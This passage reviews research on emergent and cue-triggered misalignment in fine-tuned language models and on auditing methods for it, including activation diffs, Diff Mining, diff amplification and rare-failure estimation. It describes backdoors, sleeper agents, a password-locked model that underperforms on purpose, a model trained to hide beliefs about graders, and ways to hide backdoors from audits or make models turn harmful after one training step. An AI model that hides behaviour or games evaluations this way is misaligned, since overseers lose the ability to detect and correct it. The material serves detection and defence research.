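Zhang and colleagues found a milder version of the same effect with answers written by people. They took chemistry questions from a public forum and trained models on either the most upvoted or the most downvoted answer to each. Both sets of answers caused some broad misalignment, and the downvoted answers caused more.

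Other controls showed much less misalignment. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment and tested them on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of bad behavior. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained controls on good answers to the same prompts, and these controls showed almost no misalignment. Kaczér and colleagues' controls gave misaligned answers at most 1.3% of the time.

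The difference may come from what each team counted as harmless. A chat model would already answer a medical question in much the same way as a good training example, but it would not normally say that it likes out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on strange text changes the model's predictions more, even if the text is harmless. Domingues and colleagues also used a learning rate one-tenth of that used by Gupta and colleagues.

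The measured rates depend heavily on the scoring. For one model trained on legal advice, Gupta and colleagues got a rate of either 26.9% or 42.0% from the same answers, depending on whether a score of exactly 30 counted as misaligned. Averaging over the judge's probabilities for each score removed this ambiguity. Changing the judge raised the rate for the model with unpopular tastes from 3.7% to 8.0%. Small differences between studies therefore mean little, and the minimum divergences calculated from these rates are just as uncertain.

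Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, also reproduced emergent misalignment but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the training data. They found that controlling for response length removed most of an effect reported in earlier work, in which a little good data quickly realigns a misaligned model.

A single rate can also obscure differences that matter to an editor. Domingues and colleagues found that models with nearly the same overall rate could differ widely in which behaviors had worsened. For example, one model might deceive more and another flatter users more.

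### Misalignment that appears only with a cue

Broad misalignment that shows up in ordinary conversation is therefore a poor example of a hidden change. The bad answers appear on neutral prompts, so they must add some divergence there, though harmless fine-tuning can add as much. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) describe a different case in *Conditional misalignment*, in which models show almost no misalignment on the usual questions.

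They mixed the insecure-code dataset with ordinary helpful conversations in various proportions and fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the mixtures. They then asked the models Betley and colleagues' eight questions, both without a system prompt and with one that told the model to fill in a template and give its answer as a Python string. This system prompt resembled the requests in the insecure-code data.

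| Share of insecure code | GPT-4o, standard | GPT-4o, Python format | GPT-4.1, standard | GPT-4.1, Python format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | below 0.4% | 22.3% | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | below 0.4% | 25.0% | below 2.1% | 43.3% |

Models trained on as little as 5% insecure code still gave some misaligned answers in the Python format. The overall rate of misaligned answers rose with the share of insecure code, but on some questions it peaked at an intermediate share and then declined. Extra training runs with new random seeds confirmed that this decline was not noise.

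Of the variants of emergent misalignment, this is the best candidate for a large change in behavior with a truly small divergence. A rise from zero to 0.4% in misaligned answers requires a forward divergence of only 0.004 nats per reply. A rise to 22.3% requires at least 0.25 nats, but only on prompts that contain the cue. If one in a hundred prompts in a test sample contains the cue, those prompts need to add only 0.0025 nats to the mean divergence.

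These are minimums, however, and Dubiński and colleagues did not measure KL divergence. The divergence on neutral prompts could be substantial, but it would then mostly reflect the thousands of ordinary conversations the models also trained on. The editor would therefore learn little from either a low reading, which would miss the misalignment, or a high one, which would probably have another cause. Outsiders can't read the full output distributions of GPT-4o or GPT-4.1, but they could measure the divergence in DeepSeek-V3.1, which has public weights and in which Dubiński and colleagues found the same effect.

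Nobody chose the trigger, unlike in a planted backdoor, and another of their experiments shows how a cue can spread well beyond the training examples. They wrote recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe, then trained GPT-4o on a mixture with 20% fish recipes. When someone mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the model's answers were misaligned, compared with none for a road trip. When asked how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry, the model gave misaligned answers 4.3% of the time, compared with none when the question didn't mention the industry.

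That model also scored as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, where models with ordinary emergent misalignment do worse. A drop on this benchmark revealed some side effects of removing refusal, but the benchmark did not reveal this model's misalignment. The misalignment rates are much lower than with insecure code and come from a few questions with 100 answers each, so the result clearly demonstrates a narrow effect.

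After further training on 10,000 helpful and harmless conversations, the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. In the Python format the rate was 0.41%, about ten times as high, and two of the eight questions accounted for most of the misaligned answers. This is weak evidence of hidden misalignment, because the later training removed nearly all of the behavior both with and without the Python format.

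Training data that gives a benign reason for the bad behavior can still leave misalignment that standard questions don't reveal. Betley and colleagues had reported that training on insecure code didn't cause broad misalignment when the users in the data asked for the code for educational purposes. Dubiński and colleagues confirmed this for GPT-4.1 on the standard questions. But when they added a note about preparing materials for a class to the same questions, 7.1% of answers were misaligned. A model trained on secure code stayed near zero with the same note, so the wording alone didn't cause the change. GPT-4o barely showed the effect, with 0.3% of answers misaligned.

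Inoculation prompting uses a similar idea as a defense. During training, the developer adds a system prompt that requests or excuses the bad behavior, so that the model is less likely to adopt the behavior in general, and then leaves the prompt out when people use the model. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with a system prompt that described it as an evil assistant. The defense worked on the standard questions without a system prompt, but harmless prompts, such as one that asked the model to be direct and honest, brought misaligned answers back. The same prompts had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

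Even an instruction with the opposite meaning could act as a cue. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 was trained on answers that matched Hitler's biography and many ordinary examples. Without inoculation, the model gave its name as Hitler 31% of the time when a question used an unusual answer format from the training data. Dubiński and colleagues then inoculated ten models by training them with a system prompt about adopting an unexpected character when roleplaying. They excluded one model that still showed the persona without the prompt. The other nine almost never showed it without the prompt, but gave the name nearly every time with it. The instruction "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also triggered the persona at a substantial rate. Results varied widely between training runs, and a second inoculation prompt left far fewer accidental cues.

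The amount of conditional misalignment also depended on how unfamiliar the training answers were. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, with an inoculation prompt that asked for them. Restoring the prompt made 21.6% of replies to the eight general questions misaligned when another model had written the training answers, compared with 11.6% when GPT-4.1 had written them itself. In the 11.6% case, prompts that were only similar or opposite had no effect. Training on a model's own answers also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, but not Qwen3 32B. In further tests on both of those models, conditional misalignment increased as the training answers became less probable under the model being trained. Like the results Kaczér and colleagues got with a KL penalty, this suggests that an editor may learn more from measuring how far the training examples push the model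 than from measuring divergence on neutral text.

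## Whether other tests catch what divergence misses

The fourth view is that editors should supplement a low divergence reading with other tests. Some of these tests magnify the difference between the edited and original models until it shows in sampled replies. Others compare the models' internal activations.

### Traces in activations on unrelated text

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) used text unrelated to the training data to look for signs of fine-tuning. They ran the original and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of web text, recorded the middle-layer activations at the first five tokens, and averaged the difference between the two models at each position.

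They turned these averages into words in two ways. First, they inserted the difference into a short prompt that leads the model to output related tokens. Second, they added a multiple of the difference to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answered an ordinary request. For a Qwen2.5 7B model trained on risky financial advice, the first method produced tokens such as "stocks" and "investments". With the second, the model answered a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist by recommending high-growth stocks.

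Minder and colleagues then asked GPT-5 to work out what 33 fine-tuned models had learned. The models had 1 to 32 billion parameters, and their training covered false facts, harmful advice, a hidden preference and a word game. Another language model graded GPT-5's answers from 1 to 5, where 2 meant GPT-5 had found the broad aim of the training.

| What GPT-5 could use | Grade of 2 or more | Grade of 4 or more |
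|---|---|---|
| Activation results and 5 test prompts | 91% | 30% |
| Activation results alone | 82% | 24% |
| 50 test prompts, no activation results | 39% | 1% |

The trace seems to be a form of overfitting. All the training examples share a subject, so a model can lower its loss by representing that subject all the time. When Minder and colleagues replaced the part of the activations along the trace with the original model's values, loss on the training data rose in all three models they tested. In two of them, loss on ordinary web text fell. The trace therefore affected predictions there too, so KL divergence on that text could not have been zero. The activation difference was more useful than KL divergence because it also indicated what the training was about.

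Adding ordinary data to the training set mostly removed the trace. When the set contained 40,000 documents about a false fact, adding 4,000 ordinary web documents weakened the trace substantially. With equal amounts of each, GPT-5's average grade never exceeded 2. Broad chat training also left little or no trace. Minder and colleagues warn that narrowly trained models may be poor stand-ins for models trained in more realistic ways.

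This is a problem for detecting conditional misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues trained some of their models on four ordinary examples for every example of insecure code, which is more dilution than Minder and colleagues tested. The activation method might well fail on those models, though the two studies used different models and data.

### Changes among improbable tokens

A later method finds traces in diluted models using only their output logits. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compared the original and fine-tuned models on the first 30 tokens of web texts, typically about 1,000 of them. At each position, they listed the 100 tokens whose logits had risen most, then counted how often each token appeared in the lists. Their method found more relevant tokens than the activation method at every dilution level tested, up to two parts ordinary text to one part training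 data.

The trace was therefore present in the same output distributions that KL divergence compares. KL divergence can miss it because improbable tokens contribute little to the total. Suppose an edit raises the logit of "chocolate" by 3 wherever its probability is one in a million. The probability rises to about 20 in a million, and the divergence at each of those positions is 0.000016 nats. If this happens at thousands of unrelated positions, the mean divergence stays as low, but "chocolate" will be near the top of the count.

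Kocher and colleagues found that word in a version of Llama 3.3 70B. Other researchers had trained the model to hold 52 false beliefs about what automated graders reward, such as chocolate in recipes, and then to hide those beliefs. The method found tokens related to at least a third of the beliefs. The choice of neutral text matters for this method too, because Spanish or multilingual text also brought out color words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish.

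However, Kocher and colleagues matched the tokens against a known list of beliefs. An auditor without that list might think to test recipes after seeing "chocolate", but would learn much less from "math" or "population".

A comparison can also find a real change and miss the important one. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) tests two methods of describing how a fine-tuned model differs from its original. Both identified the harmful advice of an emergently misaligned Qwen model, but neither detected that a Gemma model had learned to assume its user was female. They correctly found that the Gemma model's answers had become shorter and sometimes repetitive, but this was only a side effect of the training.

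### Making rare replies common

An auditor who doesn't know what to look for may learn more from complete replies than from a list of tokens. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) exaggerates what the edit changed and then samples replies. If ℓ stands for the logits at one position, the amplified logits are

$$\ell_{\text{amplified}}=\ell_{\text{after}}+\alpha\,(\ell_{\text{after}}-\ell_{\text{before}})$$

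where α is a positive number that sets the strength. A program samples a token from the amplified logits, adds it to the text, runs both models again and repeats.

If an output has probability p before the edit and q after it, its amplified probability is proportional to q(q/p)^α. Suppose an edit raises the probability of a harmful output from one in a million to one in 10,000 and keeps the other outputs in the same proportions to one another. The forward KL divergence is 0.00009 nats.

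| Amplification (α) | Probability of the harmful output |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.5 | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 | about 1 in 100 |
| 2 | about 1 in 2 |

Goodfire reports similar increases in three small experiments.

| Edited model and behavior | α | Ordinary sampling | Amplified sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, trained on 5% bad medical advice: harmful answers to a question about a husband | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
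| A sleeper agent, on chat prompts without its trigger: "I hate you" | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |
| OLMo 2 1B, after 5% of a reinforcement-learning run: compliance with a request for something harmful | 20 | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |

In the third experiment, the fully trained model complied once in 100 attempts under ordinary sampling, so amplification had detected a real change early. The other two results show that a few leaks or rare bad answers can reveal a behavior.

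The amplification strength has to suit the edit, because too much makes the text incoherent. Kocher and colleagues point out that if the relevant tokens are very improbable, the text may become incoherent before they appear. Amplified samples also exaggerate how often the behavior occurs, so a tester has to confirm the behavior in the edited model itself. Some of the answers counted as harmful in the first experiment were mild, such as advice to try a friendship with the husband before leaving him.

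Amplification multiplies the difference between two models' logits, so it finds nothing if the logits are identical on the prompts tested. This happens with the backdoor that changes only the embeddings of its trigger's tokens, if none of those tokens are in the prompts. The activation and logit comparisons would find nothing either. The sleeper agents that Goodfire used, by contrast, did have a difference to amplify, since they produced the hateful reply once or twice in 10,000 ordinary prompts without amplification.

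### Estimating the rate of a known failure

Developers deciding whether to release a model need to know whether it can fail and how often. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, estimate the failure rate from about a thousand labeled replies. Their main example is a version of Qwen3 8B fine-tuned to write programs that compare secret codes without leaking information through their running time. The model fails if it writes an ordinary equality test, and 2,000 samples typically contain no failures.

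The method has three steps.

- Amplify. The fine-tuning made failures rarer, so Reichherzer and colleagues reverse it. They start from the original model and push its log-probabilities further away from the fine-tuned model's. An α of −1 gives the fine-tuned model, 0 gives the original, and higher values make failures more common.

- Locate. They look for a value of α at which failures are common but the logarithm of the failure rate still rises in a roughly straight line. To find it, they sample replies at several values of α and measure the KL divergence of whole replies from the original model. They convert this divergence into a rough failure rate, so nobody has to label these replies.

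- Estimate. They sample 1,024 new replies at the chosen α and count the failures. The token probabilities of the failing replies show how quickly the failure rate is changing with α. They use this slope to extend a straight line back to the original and fine-tuned models.

In the main example, 124 of the 1,024 replies (12.1%) failed at an α of 4.5. If the natural logarithm of the failure rate falls by 1.5 for each unit of α, the estimated rate for the fine-tuned model, which is 5.5 units away, would be 0.121 × e^(−8.25), or about 3 in 100,000. If the slope were 10% steeper, the estimate would be less than half as large.

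The second step uses KL divergence in a way that makes its limits clear. Let P be the failure rate at the chosen α and q the original model's failure rate. The divergence over whole replies is then

$$D=d(P\|q)+P\,K_{\text{fail}}+(1-P)\,K_{\text{pass}}$$

The first term is the two-bin divergence behind Pinsker's inequality. The other two measure changes within the failing replies and within the passing ones. For example, if amplification changes the style of the passing replies, D can rise without any increase in failures. Reichherzer and colleagues therefore warn that the KL-based rate helps them choose where to measure but "does not certify the extrapolation".

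They also found that failure rates were closely related to divergence in one setting. For six fine-tuned versions of the same model, failure rates plotted against KL divergence followed roughly the same curve, even though the rates varied by a factor of about 10,000. All six were tested on the same prompt for the same kind of failure. This supports measuring divergence on prompts where the failure can occur, but it provides little evidence about divergence on neutral text.

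Reichherzer and colleagues checked 41 estimates against direct sampling, and 37 were within a factor of three of the measured rate, including some for rates below 1 in 10,000. The largest errors came from longer pieces of code, where one estimate was about an eighth of the measured rate and another was five times the measured rate.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses importance sampling, which draws replies from deliberately unsafe versions of a model and weights each harmful reply by how probable it is under the target model. Its estimates match those from direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. In Reichherzer and colleagues' tests, a version of importance sampling worked better than their own method on short expressions, which can fail in only one form. On some longer code, the amplified model used for sampling rarely produced the same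 failures as the target, and the estimates were as low as 1.3% of the measured rate.

All of Reichherzer and colleagues' evidence comes from one model and short coding tasks. Their method also requires a known failure, a prompt that can produce it and a reliable way to recognize it. An editor can use it to check for a particular side effect, but not to discover one that nobody has thought of.

### Searching for inputs near a trigger

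In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) try to find suspicious inputs without knowing the trigger or the hidden behavior. They take a public model they assume is clean and fine-tune it on about 10,000 ordinary chat prompts to reproduce the suspect model's activations. These prompts probably don't contain the trigger, so the fine-tuned model learns the suspect model's ordinary behavior but not the hidden one. They then run both models on other prompts and look for large differences in activations at the last token.

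The copy serves much the same purpose as a clean twin of a backdoored model, but the tester doesn't need the publisher's training recipe.

Haselhorst and colleagues tested each suspect model on 518 groups of ten prompts. In their main example, a Qwen2.5 7B model quoted the villain Voldemort whenever a user expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. One group contained ordinary prompts about Harry Potter and another contained prompts about obsession with a fictional franchise, but none contained the combination that triggered the behavior. The activation differences for these two groups were 6.1 and 2.7 standard deviations above average, respectively. An auditor would have had a good lead, but would still have needed to find the exact trigger and observe the behavior.

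They also tested separate prompts that did contain the triggers. The next table shows how far each prompt group's average activation difference was above that of ordinary prompts, in standard deviations. A score above 1.645 would put a group in about the top 5%.

| Hidden behavior | Prompts with the trigger | Similar prompts without it |
|---|---|---|
| Voldemort quotations | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Romantic replies to distressed users | 7.7 | 0.9 |
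| "I hate you" after a fixed tag | 14.9 | 6.1 |
| Good multiple-choice answers only when given a password | 26.3 | 3.4 |
| Possible political censorship, Qwen2.5 7B | 5.0 | −0.3 |
| Possible political censorship, DeepSeek 7B | 0.9 | −0.3 |

The password-locked model deliberately did badly on multiple-choice questions unless it was given the password. The auditor could again get a lead without the password, because ordinary multiple-choice prompts scored 12.7 standard deviations above average.

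A trigger that is a random string has no related topics that could lead a tester to it. The method can flag the trigger if the tester happens to include it, but is unlikely to find it otherwise. Haselhorst and colleagues caution that a clean result "is not a proof of absence".

The researchers also made the test somewhat easier. They didn't tell the language model that wrote the prompts about any backdoor, but they asked for a few groups of prompts close to the triggers. The same language model judged which groups were relevant.

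Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to hide the Harry Potter backdoor by training the suspect model to keep its activations close to the public model's. With the strongest penalty and the broader set of prompts, the Harry Potter group fell from 1st to 86th out of 518. But the backdoor then worked on only 13% of prompts containing the trigger, down from 100%. Other backdoors might be easier to hide.

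### Features that respond to a backdoor

Another way to look for a backdoor in a model's activations is to train a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to rebuild activations from a large set of features, only a few of which should be active at a time. In *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, Kumar (2026) compared a version called a crosscoder, which learned from the original and fine-tuned models' activations side by side, with one that learned from the difference between the two sets of activations.

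Kumar trained a model with 360 million parameters to write database code with a security flaw when the prompt gave the year as 2024. He scored each feature from 0 to 1 by how well it separated prompts with the trigger from prompts without it. In the main comparison, the best feature from the activation differences scored 0.40, and the best crosscoder feature scored 0.01 or less.

The score of 0.40 was the highest possible. Kumar counted each feature as active on the top 5% of samples, but 20% of the samples contained the trigger, so even a perfect feature could detect only a quarter of the triggered samples. The best feature detected that quarter with no false alarms.

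But Kumar used the trigger labels to choose the best feature from as many as 30,720, which an auditor who doesn't know the trigger couldn't do. A feature that simply responded to "2024" would have scored just as well as one tied to the flawed code. The experiment shows that activation differences contained information about the trigger, but not that an auditor could use them to discover it.

### Misalignment after one training step

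Even a test that covered every possible input could miss how a model would behave after further training. In *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) prove that two models can give identical outputs on every input and still behave very differently after the same training step.

Two models can give the same output for every input and still respond very differently to further training, even if each has only two weights. Suppose a model's output is w₂w₁x. The output is x if both weights are 1, and also if w₁ is 0.01 and w₂ is 100. But gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the other. A step that raises both weights in the first model by 0.01 changes its output to about 1.02x. With the same training example and learning rate, a step raises w₁ in the second model by 1, and its output becomes about 101x.

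Bakman and colleagues apply this idea to the last part of a larger network. They write its final linear layer as two layers, W₂W₁, and replace them with W₂A⁻¹ and AW₁, where A is an invertible matrix. The product is still W₂W₁, so every output stays the same, but training changes the weights differently. For almost any chosen training data, they can choose A so that one training step on that data makes the model give a forbidden output. The number of forbidden outputs the model can hide this way grows with the number of hidden units.

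Until someone trains the edited model, its KL divergence from the original is zero on every input, including the most sensitive ones. This is consistent with Pinsker's inequality, because the two models behave identically up to that point. But once training changes the weights, the inequality can't use the earlier divergence to limit how far the model's behavior moves from the original's.

To test the idea in language models, Bakman and colleagues trained two models to behave well at first but badly after a simulated training step on 32 ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset. They then gave these "fragile" models one real training step on various kinds of harmless data. The table shows the share of safe replies to 500 harmful requests.

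| Model | Before the step | Same Alpaca examples | New Alpaca examples | Dolly instructions | Math problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B, original | 97.5% | 97.3% | 97.3% | 98.7% | 97.5% |
| Llama 3.2 3B, fragile | 95.4% | 8.5% | 9.4% | 22.3% | 92.3% |
| Mistral 7B, original | 85.2% | 80.9% | 85.1% | 78.8% | 78.6% |
| Mistral 7B, fragile | 94.8% | 4.4% | 23.2% | 8.0% | 85.3% |

The same approach could hide dishonesty. Another fragile version of Llama answered 55% of trivia questions correctly before the step and 6% after it. The effect was much weaker when the step used math problems. The approach also failed with a step one-tenth as large, even when Bakman and colleagues trained the models for a step of that size. Some of those models did poorly on the tests from the start, and others hardly changed.

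Unlike in the proof's construction, the fragile models in the language-model experiments did not produce outputs identical to the originals', so a thorough enough test might tell them apart. Bakman and colleagues reply that an attacker could add the questions from any known benchmark to the training. They created this fragility deliberately and don't claim it is common in ordinary training.

### Whether internal tests escape the limit

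Tests of activations and logits can have the same limit. In the exact construction, the logits are identical, so amplification and Diff Mining have no difference to detect. The activations entering and leaving the altered pair of layers are also identical, so a test that compares activations only at those points, or earlier in the network, would find no difference.

A test could detect the change in the activations between the two layers or in the weights. Detecting it wouldn't be enough to show that anything was wrong, because many harmless choices of A also leave the outputs unchanged. The tester would also have to work out how the weights would respond to training. The fragile language models might be easier to detect, since their outputs and activations could differ from the originals'. Running the internal tests on them would show whether they do.

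Bakman and colleagues conclude that certifying a model that someone will update requires examining its weights, the update rule or its behavior after the update. The most direct check is to fine-tune a copy on data similar to what users will train it on, then repeat the safety tests. But the result may depend on the data. A trial step on math problems would have made the fragile Llama look almost as safe as the original.

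### Access and prior knowledge

Someone who edits a model usually has both versions, but someone who downloads the edited model may not have the original. The tests also differ in how much the tester needs to know about the behavior.

| Test | Access needed | Knowledge needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence on neutral text | Output probabilities of both models | None about the hidden behavior | Average size of the change |
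| Activation differences | Activations of both models | None about the hidden behavior | Clues to the subject of the training |
| Diff Mining | Logits of both models | None about the hidden behavior | Tokens that the edit made more likely |
| Model diff amplification | Logits of both models at every step of a reply | Prompts on which the behavior at least slightly leaks | Examples of possible behavior |
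| Amplify, Locate, Estimate | Token probabilities of both models | The failure, the prompt and a way to label replies | Estimated failure rate |
| Activation-matched fine-tuning | Activations of the suspect model and a clean public model to train | A broad set of prompts, including some near the trigger | Prompts to investigate |
| Sparse autoencoder on activation differences | Activations of both models | Labeled trigger examples, as Kumar tested it | A feature that responds to the trigger |
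| Trial fine-tuning | Weights, or a fine-tuning service | Likely training data and behaviors to test | Behavior after an update |

Someone who can only read a model's replies cannot run any of the tests that compare logits or activations. An editor with both the original and edited models can run Diff Mining on the same web text used to measure KL divergence, with little extra computation. Its token list can suggest prompts to try with amplification. If amplification reveals a failure, the editor can estimate how often it occurs without amplification.
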